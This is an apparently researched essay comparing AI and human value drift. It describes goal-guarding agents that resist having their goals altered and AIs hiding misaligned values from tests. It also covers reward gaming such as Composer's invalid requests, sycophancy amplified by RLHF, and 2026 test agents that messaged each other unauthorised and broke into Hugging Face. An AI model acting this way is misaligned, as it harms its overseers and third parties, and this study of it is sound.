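Researchers have changed a language model's answers about right and wrong by training it on lists of numbers, which would have no such effect on a person. This looks like a difference in kind between AI and human learning, but whether it is one depends on which of at least two reasonable meanings of "different in kind" is used.

### Two tests

The range test is whether an AI's update rule lies outside the whole human range. Researchers could apply it by giving an AI and a thousand people the same arguments and checking whether the AI responds in a way that none of the people do. The component test is whether the AI's rule lacks something that nearly all human rules contain. Applying it requires a theory of how people learn, because nobody can observe the components of a rule directly.

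The tests can give opposite answers. Suppose people's responsiveness to evidence ranges from 0 to 1.5 times the Bayesian amount, and an AI's is 3. The AI is outside the human range, but its rule has the same parts as Ana's, with one number higher. Another AI might not care at all what others think of it. Its rule lacks a part that nearly everyone's has, but the AI may still be inside the human range if a few people don't care either.

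The range test can find differences too easily. A new person has about a 0.2% chance of scoring higher or lower than all of a thousand others on any one measure. Across a hundred unrelated measures, the chance of this happening at least once is about 18%. An AI should count as different in kind only if it is far outside the range, or outside it on something important.

The component test has its own difficulty, because learners can share a component but little else. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. One reader compared it to the word "the", which appears in every kind of English document. A component matters to the comparison with people only if it affects how a learner's beliefs or values change.

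### One human design and many possible minds

Yudkowsky's case for a difference in kind begins with evolution. In a companion essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he argues that the complex machinery in human brains must be nearly universal because it needs many genes that work together. A gene that helps only alongside another gene gives little advantage until the other is common, so each gene has to spread through almost the whole species before evolution can build on it.

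*Human universal*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example of six genes that are useful only together. If 10% of people have each gene, independently of the others, only one person in a million has all six. Even if 90% had each gene, nearly half of all people would lack at least one. One bird may therefore have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. *On Universality and Uniqueness*, by the psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), had earlier used evolution to explain how a universal human nature can coexist with inherited differences in personality.

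If this is right, people's innate ways of learning should have mostly the same parts, with different settings. The Danish students' differences in responsiveness would be differences in settings. But the argument covers only inherited mechanisms, and people also learn how to learn. A statistics course can change how someone treats evidence, and a bad experience can change whose arguments she trusts. The argument also allows exceptions, since a single mutation can disable a whole complex adaptation, according to LessWrong.

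Yudkowsky thinks the minds someone could build vary far more than human minds do. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit inside a tiny dot, and two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats all minds as software and concludes that infinitely many are possible.

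The map shows how different an AI could be, but developers don't choose designs at random. A commenter under MinibearRex's repost of Yudkowsky's essay was responding to the fear that an AI might torture simulated people. He argued that the likelihood of such an AI depends on what developers aim for and how they might miss, and has almost nothing to do with how much of the map such minds occupy.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion also counts against a general answer. There are about two to the trillionth power possible minds whose designs fit in a trillion bits, so a claim about all of them, such as "AI learning is always different in kind from human learning", has that many chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, which makes the same argument, suggests that the answer to most questions about AI may depend on the exact design. Anyone arguing for a difference in kind therefore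 has to identify a particular design and what it lacks.

### An AI that guards its goals

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes identifies Approval Reward as a component that people have and that he expects reinforcement-learning agents to lack by default. He argues that these agents would not treat their own goals as people treat theirs.

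Suppose an AI wants to cure cancer and can plan ahead. If it stopped wanting this next week, it would be less likely to find a cure, so it has a reason to preserve that desire. What such an agent wants to want follows from what it already wants. According to one theory, what people want to want comes mostly from approval, which gives them no particular reason to keep their desires fixed.

Byrnes doubts that an agent would come to accept change once it had been through enough of it. Even if programmers had altered the agent's rewards many times, it would always plan around its current desires, which would give it a reason to resist the next alteration.

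People also guard their goals, though less strongly. Byrnes acknowledges that approval can mildly lock in people's desires, because their values affect whom they admire, and the people they admire affect their values in turn. Someone who hopes to impress a particular person next year also has a reason not to change too much before then.

If Ana's AI guarded its goals successfully, its values would drift less than hers. The gap between them could still grow, because Ana would keep changing and the AI would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change it to match. But it might fail to resist, since wanting to keep a goal doesn't by itself stop a developer's training program from changing the AI's weights.

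Byrnes expects the drive to be missing because of how programmers write reward functions, the code that decides how much reward an agent gets. He says that in nearly all published work, this code responds to the agent's actions and their results. Approval Reward also responds to a person's thoughts, including imagined reactions, and Byrnes doesn't think anybody knows how to write that into an AI.

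### Predicting what a year will do

Another argument is that people can't predict how an AI will change. If Ana takes a job in a prison, her sister can guess roughly what a year there will do to her, because people have always watched each other change. People have no comparable experience of fine-tuning. An AI Alignment Forum entry lists traits we can assume in almost any human stranger, such as the usual senses, a language, and feelings of happiness and anger. We can't assume that a random AI has these traits.

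If a developer fine-tunes a model on the articles Ana reads in a day, the model could change far more or far less than she does, because the developer chooses the learning rate. Comparing how much they read therefore doesn't help. The model could also change in ways nobody would expect of her. For example, training on bad car advice led a model to suggest robbing a bank.

This depends on what observers know, and they can learn more. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith points out that researchers can train a model on one set of situations and test it on others. They can also repeat the experiment on identical copies, which nobody can do with Ana. In time, developers might predict a model's response to training better than Ana's sister can predict the effect of the prison.

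Such tests would fail if an AI behaved well only because it was trying to pass them. Developers would also have to repeat them whenever they adopted a new training method. For now, a developer may not know which changes to look for, whereas Ana's sister can warn her about the job before she takes it. This makes an AI's drift harder to correct, but it doesn't show that the AI's update rule is outside the human range or lacks a human component.

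### Human text and unusual humans

The argument that AI learning differs from human learning only in degree starts from the fact that language models are pre-trained on human writing, which puts them in an unusual part of Yudkowsky's map. Byrnes agrees that they show some approval-like behaviour, though he doesn't measure it. In the experiments, most models moved towards the majority more readily than people did. That is consistent with Byrnes's view, but a model can copy a majority without wanting its approval.

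Some people may also lack the component. Byrnes says that "something like 99%" of humans are motivated to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and that the rest are sociopaths and similar people, but he gives no source for the figure. Such people can apparently do well in ordinary society, since he describes a former boss as a high-functioning sociopath who later became head of research at a major American university.

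Approval Reward may also vary in strength among everyone else. Byrnes believes that much of the variation in human personality comes from the same innate drives being stronger in some people than in others. If so, an AI without Approval Reward would be at zero on a scale where some people are close to zero. Calling this a missing component rather than a very low setting is partly a choice of words.

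One reader of Byrnes's essay claimed to have deliberately altered the drive by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. The reader reported that afterwards they felt pride in selfish acts and were hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. Nobody has checked this single account, but if it is accurate, people can change more about how they respond to approval than one might expect.

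Even if each AI resembled some human, a group of AIs could still be unlike any human group, and comparing AIs with people one at a time would miss this difference. Byrnes's estimate implies a 99.6% chance that at least nine people on a ward of ten chosen at random care about norms for their own sake. If ten AIs without this drive ran the ward, none of them would care about norms in this way. Byrnes thinks human institutions work mainly because nearly everyone is willing to enforce their rules, and he expects that to fail as such AIs become more numerous and powerful.

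### Byrnes's three cases

Byrnes gives different answers for three types of AI. He is confident that advanced agents built around reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward by default, and that so would "rational agents", the idealised agents of decision theory, which choose whatever best serves a consistent set of goals. As far as he can tell, Approval Reward can't even be added to the usual mathematics for rational agents in a way that would reproduce its effects in people.

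Optimists about advanced AI built from language models point to the approval-like behaviour of present models. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and will break down as the models become more powerful. On who is right, Byrnes writes "Beats me." He feels unable to join the debate because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

Real systems can also belong to more than one type, since developers commonly pre-train a model and then apply reinforcement learning. Byrnes gives reasons to expect Approval Reward-like behaviour from the imitation in pre-training, and reasons to expect none from reinforcement learning. The result may depend on how much of what the model learned from people survives the later training, and his three cases don't settle that.

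A language model has no hypothalamus, so it can't contain the brain circuit that Byrnes proposes, but it could contain something that does the same job. Carlsmith argues for comparing how whole systems behave, since human behaviour also comes from a complicated mix of mechanisms. This seems right for judging drift, as long as the comparison includes new situations. Until something unusual happens, a model that wants approval could behave identically to one that imitates someone who wants approval.

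### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Carlsmith mainly asks whether human-likeness matters for safety. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that Hanson also criticised. He reads it as arguing that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange motives, that the future such an AI most wants would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI would be able to bring that future about.

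Carlsmith calls an AI's motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, even if people don't share those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count. He thinks pre-training makes human-like motives more likely, because a model learns what people mean by honesty before anyone trains it to be honest. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. But a model can understand honesty without caring about it, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs built with current techniques will have strange motives.

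He accepts that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, but denies that this is enough to make the behaviour catastrophic. He compares such an AI to programs that label photographs. These programs mislabel certain altered images that people label correctly, so they probably don't recognise cats as we do, yet they label most new photographs well enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI would be dangerous only if the two concepts differed in a situation where it could do serious harm, and if schmonesty permitted that harm. Two honest people also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous.

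The analogy between AIs and humans works better for some motives than for others. If an AI uses honesty to rule out certain actions, it only has to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. If it tries to create the best possible future, it will search for extreme outcomes, where a slight difference in values may matter enormously. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, not AIs that people would trust to run the world.

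An AI that pursues a long-term goal may look for ways around its own prohibitions. If it refuses to lie, for example, it may find a way to take power without lying. It may also hide its intentions until it has a good opportunity. Carlsmith thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, even though it might work. He hopes less powerful AIs will help people find an alternative first.

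His hopes are harder to apply to an AI that keeps learning. He would like developers to finish improving an AI and test it thoroughly before they give it a chance to do serious harm. In a later talk, he compared this to getting to know a simulated human before trusting him with a high-stakes job, and not giving him an intelligence-enhancing drug just as he starts. Ana's AI changes every year, so a test of its honesty in year one may be weak evidence of its honesty in year twelve. By then it may have met cases where schmonesty and honesty differ, or its concept of schmonesty may have changed.

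In the same talk, Carlsmith also considered the possibility that AIs will be more human-like than most people expect, because developers shape their characters from human writing. That might not make them safer. Developers want AIs to accept retraining and shutdown, and few people would willingly accept the equivalents, so an AI with a human-like character might react badly to being in that position.

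### Building in the missing drives

If a missing drive is the problem, developers could try to supply it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how they might do this in a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. He would include Approval Reward and what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. He would remove, or nearly remove, the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. He notes that one advantage of following a human template is that people could use their experience of each other to think of what might go wrong.

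An AI motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would care only about how people felt. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in respecting what people want. He doesn't know the right balance, since too much sympathy would override everything else and too little would have no effect.

The AI would also need to feel sympathy for the right things. People seem to have innate responses to faces, voices and other signs of a fellow human, but they still disagree about whether the feelings of flies matter. An AI could end up caring as little about people as most people do about bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

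Byrnes also worries that people's good behaviour may depend on the chance of getting caught. An AI powerful enough to escape any consequences might lie freely, or alter people's brains to make them admire it more. After arguing both sides at length, he thinks pride in being honest can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in a certain way. For instance, a person who hates feeling confused may come to admire clear and truthful people, and then take pride in being one. He prefers this to training an AI to seek a particular person's approval, because such an AI could learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest.

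Even with a faithful copy of human drives, an AI might respond to experience in ways that no person does, because it would not develop its values while growing up in a human body, at human speed, among other humans. If it had every component of a human update rule, it would be no different from us by the component test, but it could still be outside the human range. Byrnes has no complete plan for any of this, and expects even his favourite proposal to fail.

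Byrnes also describes what he calls the value drift dilemma. If programmers permanently fix some of an AI's values, such as its opposition to torture, they prevent moral growth and may create an AI that breaks when the world changes radically. If they don't, nobody can predict what the AI will want after such changes. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards leaving values open to change and relying partly on the AI to protect the ones it considers important. He points out that people face the same dilemma about their own future and have mostly left their values open. Giving an AI human drives might therefore remove a difference in kind, but it would not stop the AI's values from drifting.

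## How far AI values have drifted in tests

In most tests of drift in AI systems, researchers instruct a language model to hold certain values, give it conversations or tasks, and check whether it still acts on those instructions at the end. In a few, they let a system add to its own memory or produce its own training data, and check whether it becomes less safe. None of these tests lasts long enough to resemble Ana's twenty years of reading, and few measure values the model had before the test began.

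### Characters in a simulated society

The closest equivalent to a human panel study is *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, in which three language models played 1,238 characters. Each character had the background and values of a real respondent to the World Values Survey. Each had about six one-on-one conversations with other characters, on topics such as water limits for farmers. The character's memory stored a summary of every conversation and notes on how it might affect the character's values, so that changes could build up.

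Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged how far each character's values over the whole history differed from those in the first two conversations. It used two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival and security to self-expression. Moving from one side of a scale to the middle counted as a change under the strict scheme but not the lenient one.

| Model | Showed assigned values at first (strict) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
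|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The researchers note that these low rates are consistent with the stability of human values found in long-term studies, but they don't claim that a series of simulated conversations corresponds to any period of human life.

The design also favours stability. Every character received the instruction that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time and repeated engagement to change. The first two conversations make up about a third of the whole history, so a character who changed completely in the third conversation could still look partly unchanged. The judge gave both ratings in a single answer, which may have made them more alike. Two people also rated 40 conversations, and the judge's agreement with them was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is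 what chance would produce.

Fewer than half of the characters showed their assigned values even at the start. Characters randomly assigned to argue persuasively were especially likely to depart from them. With Gemma, 10% of characters were assigned a combination of traditional values and a concern for survival, but 39% showed it at the end. Only 6.4% of characters drifted after their first two conversations, so most of the movement in the simulated population came from characters failing to take on their assigned values in the first place.

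### A goal under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model to pursue one goal, either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of money the model put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A share of 80% without pressure and 60% with it gives a score of 0.2.

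The models' drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift. The higher scores may partly reflect unclear instructions, since a fund manager simply told to make money might reasonably think that investors' complaints about pollution matter too.

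In a harder version, models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. They drifted more when the first phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 quarters. Models were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought in the first phase than at not buying similar ones.

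To find out why the length of the first phase mattered, Arike and colleagues replaced it with a single long message that repeated one token. The models mostly drifted much less, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the effect. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their past behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. A model that copies nonsense can't trade, which the score counts as drift even though the model hasn't adopted another goal.

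*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic test with clearer instructions and found that every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running, and could see the record of its drift over 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a longer takeover test with a temporary goal. This weakness is not unique to AI, since people also pick up the habits of a workplace they join.

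In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions partway through. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers count this as drift from the new goal, though we would probably call a person who did the same thing stubborn.

### Instructions against trained values

A model's training can also give it preferences that conflict with its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks, with a rule to follow throughout. One rule required the model to export users' records without anonymizing them, because the raw data was more useful. Comments in the code then argued for privacy, and some warned of fines. In the reverse test, the rule required anonymity and the comments argued for usefulness.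 The researchers ran each test ten times and tested two other conflicts the same way, security against convenience and security against efficiency.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule against anonymity when the comments argued for privacy, but almost never broke the rule protecting anonymity. GPT-5 mini at first obeyed a rule to skip a security check for speed, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. Saebo and colleagues shuffled the tasks, so the increase in rule-breaking wasn't due to later tasks being harder. But each task added more comments, so the increase could come from the growing number of arguments or the growing length of the record.

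Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. Some rule-breaking in the tests was probably accidental, because a second check for deliberate violations didn't flag it.

Drift away from a rule can show that a value is stable. Suppose Ana's hospital tells her to stop asking confused patients for consent. If she obeys on Monday but is asking everyone again by Friday, she has gone back to acting on values she held all along. GPT-5 mini's return to the security check looks similar. This behavior is still a weakness, because anyone who can edit the code could invent a security problem to make the model ignore legitimate instructions.

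Low drift can be just as hard to interpret. Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated emergency department, with instructions to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the model to go by medical need. Most of the recent models largely kept to the insurance rule, which counts as low drift. Ana would probably have started seeing the sickest patients first and scored worse than those models.

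### Systems that change themselves

Ana's AI is supposed to learn as it goes, but the trading and coding models learned only from the text in front of them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested systems that improve themselves. In one method, a model sets its own programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The researchers followed two models through 200 steps of this training and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Both gradually became less safe, although nothing in the training data was explicitly harmful. In another experiment, a model that trained itself to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing websites.

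Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues had a large coding model work through three rounds of software problems and write down useful strategies. The model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful programs before this, but only 54.4% when it had access to its notes. Deleting the notes would presumably restore its old behaviour. A human programmer seems very unlikely to become so much more willing to write malicious software because she had kept notes on ordinary repairs.

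In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, a model's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have drawn the wrong lesson, that refunds earn high ratings. The model's beliefs about how to succeed may have changed rather than its values. The test used only ten questions at a time, so it shows that a sudden change can happen but not how often.

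The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Telling the coding model to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Notes can also change small decisions that a user may not see. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied systems that remember a user's personality traits, such as impatience or thrift. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is thrifty might choose the cheapest safety equipment when ordering for someone else. In 105 scenarios, such irrelevant preferences worsened the settings that models chose for their tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. All eight models were affected. Because the researchers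 refined the scenarios to expose the problem, these rates don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

Errors can also accumulate as a system rewrites its notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort how strong a preference seems. A note that a patient would rather not take painkillers at night might become a note that he dislikes painkillers, and later that he refuses them. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a loop in which an agent breaks a rule, gets a higher reward, remembers this, and breaks the rule more readily next time. Other agents may then copy the behaviour, much as new nurses copy the practices on their ward.

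### Drift that nobody sees

Clymer and colleagues, who imagined Agent-0, explain how an AI's growing memories could let its values change unnoticed. Developers correct the changes they can detect, but if some copies of the AI develop the wrong values in ways that no test reveals, those copies survive every round of correction and become more common.

This requires hidden misalignment to arise in the first place. Clymer and colleagues consider the possibility that there are far more ways for a model to seem aligned while having other goals than to be aligned, so a long series of changes would tend to produce hidden misalignment. They also raise the objection that hiding bad values requires a very specific arrangement too, so random changes might be more likely to produce obvious misbehaviour, which developers would fix. They knew of no experiment that had tested the argument's assumptions.

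Two simulations suggest that the loss of alignment depends on the initial mix of agents and on whether deception is penalized. In the first, 10,000 agents differed in how quickly they drifted and whether developers could detect it. Correction removed most of the fast drifters, so drift slowed, and the population lost about as much alignment between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 20 and 40. But when few of the original agents drifted slowly, undetectable misalignment built up before correction could slow the drift. In the second simulation, each correction also made an imperfect lie detector slightly less reliable, and alignment fell to zero unless fooling the detector carried a penalty.

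In a small experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary examples of following instructions, then gave it dilemmas in which it could break the law to protect itself. Its values drifted little. GPT-4o mini became worse and then improved, which the researchers couldn't explain.

One reader replied that when further training damages a model's fine-tuning, the model naturally tends to revert towards the base model, its state after pre-training. It might then behave badly and incoherently, but it would have no particular reason to acquire a secret goal. The reader allowed that AIs with a different design might respond differently. The reader also argued that if developers reward a model for completing tasks and it comes to care about the wrong things, calling this drift is misleading because the training directly caused it.

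The reply fits some of Shao and colleagues' results, such as the computer-operating model that stopped refusing harmful instructions. It fits others less well, because one of the two models they followed for 200 steps began as a base model and had less fine-tuning to lose. It also explains little about drift through memory, since notes can lead a model to new behavior while leaving its fine-tuning intact. The customer-service model, for example, learned its habit of giving refunds from experience.

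Models have so far shown little sign of concealing such changes. Arike and colleagues asked models to state their goals at the end of the trading test, and the models that drifted furthest stated the wrong goal most often. This is mildly reassuring about those models, though they are now old. But tests that score behaviour would miss a model that had changed its values and kept behaving well, just as Ana could miss such a change in Ben.

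### Setting the results beside human panels

The AI tests differ from human panel studies both in what could drift and in how long they lasted.

| Test | What could drift | Length | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated society | A character's assigned values | About six short conversations | An actor staying in character |
| Trading | A goal in the instructions | Mostly 10 to 30 scored steps | A manager keeping to a target despite complaints |
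| Coding | A rule in the instructions | 12 tasks | An employee following a rule she may dislike |
| Self-changing systems | Safe behaviour from training | From three rounds of notes to 200 training steps | A worker picking up habits on the job |

The low drift rates in the simulated society can't show that GPT-4o's values are as stable as a person's, because the model was playing characters, and an actor can play a traditional farmer consistently whether or not his own values are stable. High scores in the trading test don't show that GPT-4o's values are less stable, either, because a model can stop following an instruction without any change in the values it already had. The tests of self-changing systems come closer to measuring a model's own values, since the refusals came from training. But a model might refuse fewer requests because its notes distract it, rather than because it gives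 less weight to avoiding harm.

The lengths are also hard to compare. The instructions limited each reply in the simulated society to 30 words, so a character's six conversations probably came to less than 2,000 words, about as much as two people say over lunch. Few people would change their basic values in that time. The longest trading runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, but that is still far less than a person reads and hears between two interviews of a panel study.

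Panels can also separate lasting changes from temporary ones, whereas most of the trading and coding tests ended before the pressure was removed. By a panel's standard, all of that drift would be temporary, because it would disappear once the text that caused it was gone. Drift through notes or self-training can last longer.

To match the human panels more closely, researchers could ask a model for its own answers to a values questionnaire, without assigning it a character, and repeat the questions over months of ordinary use with its memory switched on. They could then give the same questionnaire to a copy of the model with an empty memory to find out how much of the change came from those months. Human panels can't make this comparison because nobody can interview a participant as they would have been without the years between surveys.

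## How fast AI systems change and who corrects them

Even if Ana's AI drifted no further than she did from reading the same books, its drift would be more worrying if it happened faster or if nobody could correct it. Some AI systems change very quickly. People do correct them, by rating their answers, testing them before release and sometimes shutting them down. It is less clear that these corrections come in time or always push in the right direction.

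### Several updates a day

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its model Composer on users' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The process takes about five hours, so users could get four new versions in a day.

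This documents how often a model can change, but not how fast its values do. The reported gains are practical, such as about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies from users in one comparison. More than 1,700 updates a year could add up to a large drift if most of them moved the model's values in the same direction. But Ana's brain also changes every day, so counting updates is a poor way to compare her with an AI. It is still an inference that an AI that learned about right and wrong in this way would drift hundreds of times faster than a person.

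Everyone who uses a new version of Composer gets the same change. If a thousand nurses each drift by 1 unit in random directions, their average typically moves by only about 0.03 units, whereas giving a thousand copies of a model the same 1-unit update moves their average by the full unit. But a correction reaches every copy just as quickly, while a hospital has to train or persuade each nurse to treat patients differently. Composer's shared updates are documented, but whether they make drift more dangerous overall is a matter of inference, because it depends on how soon somebody notices a bad update.

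### Ratings, principles and tests

Many chatbots learn partly from people's approval. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and then grades the chatbot's answers. High grades affect the chatbot much as Zoe's pleasure affected Ana. But raters can only approve of what they see, whereas in Byrnes's theory people also reward themselves for imagined approval.

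A model can learn to avoid disapproval without doing what people wanted. Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer made an invalid request to another program. Composer avoided a bad score that way, so it learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A nurse might similarly avoid criticism by passing difficult patients to a colleague. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tasks, because people who need their work done will complain.

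People can complain only about changes they can see. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which a research model increasingly probed the limits of its test environment, and training then reinforced the habit. The company discovered this only when it reviewed the records after a serious incident.

Developers can also write down principles and have another model grade answers on how well they follow those principles. This is closer to the public rules Hadfield describes than to a colleague's informal approval, although the model being trained still learns from a score.

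Tests before release can keep a model away from the public, though they don't change the model itself. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### When approval teaches flattery

People often like to hear that they are right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a modest preference of this kind into a strong habit. A common type of reward model assumes that

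*odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = e^(score of A − score of B)*

Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user twice as often as one that corrects him. The agreeing answer then scores 0.69 higher, which is the logarithm of 2. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, an idealised version of training changes the model as follows:

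*new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(pressure × score difference)*

The pressure measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. A model that initially agreed with the false belief 40% of the time would agree 57% of the time at a pressure of 1 and 84% at a pressure of 3, although the raters' preference is the same in both cases. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 7% at a pressure of 3.

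The same formula makes a model more honest if raters prefer corrections. To find out which preference is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The average score favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest, which were the majority. Yet a model trained by reinforcement learning on such scores agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than it had before that training.

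Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, flattery should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues expect this but haven't tested it. Composer learns from such people, though code that doesn't run will annoy them even if the model flatters them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may also share a bias. Checking that they agree would not remove it, just as comparing ten nurses who have all drifted in the same way would not reveal the drift.

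One remedy for flattery is to deduct points when an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from making flattery more common, but this method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and they haven't tried it on a model in training. They also see their results as a reason to rely more on explicit rules and less on raters.

Flattery makes drift harder to see. A model that has learned to flatter people could tell Ana that family comes first and tell a stranger that it doesn't, and both would conclude that the model shared their values.

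### How long correction took in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was a running copy of a model with its own task, and most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. These are the main dates in OpenAI's account:

| Date | Event | Days since the first sign |
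|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves an unauthorised message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of this activity | about 14 |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage the agents caused, and their repairs also wipe the messages | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages again | 57 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly | 65 |
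| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 69 |

The correction lag, the time from a change to the first effective response, depends on which change we count from. OpenAI identified its agents' part in the attack nine days after the break-in, but nearly ten weeks after the behaviour behind it first appeared. The repairs in early July don't count as effective, because the agents were exchanging messages again within days. The leaders responsible for those repairs didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

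Hugging Face reacted sooner than OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some access and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. But outsiders can't react to what they don't know about. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and it told the government in September.

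Some of these delays were avoidable. OpenAI has programs that scan its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI made the estimate after studying what the agents had done. Its staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

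A lag of nine days is long for agents that send thousands of messages a day, because so much can change between corrections, though it would be short for a colleague whose views were slowly hardening.

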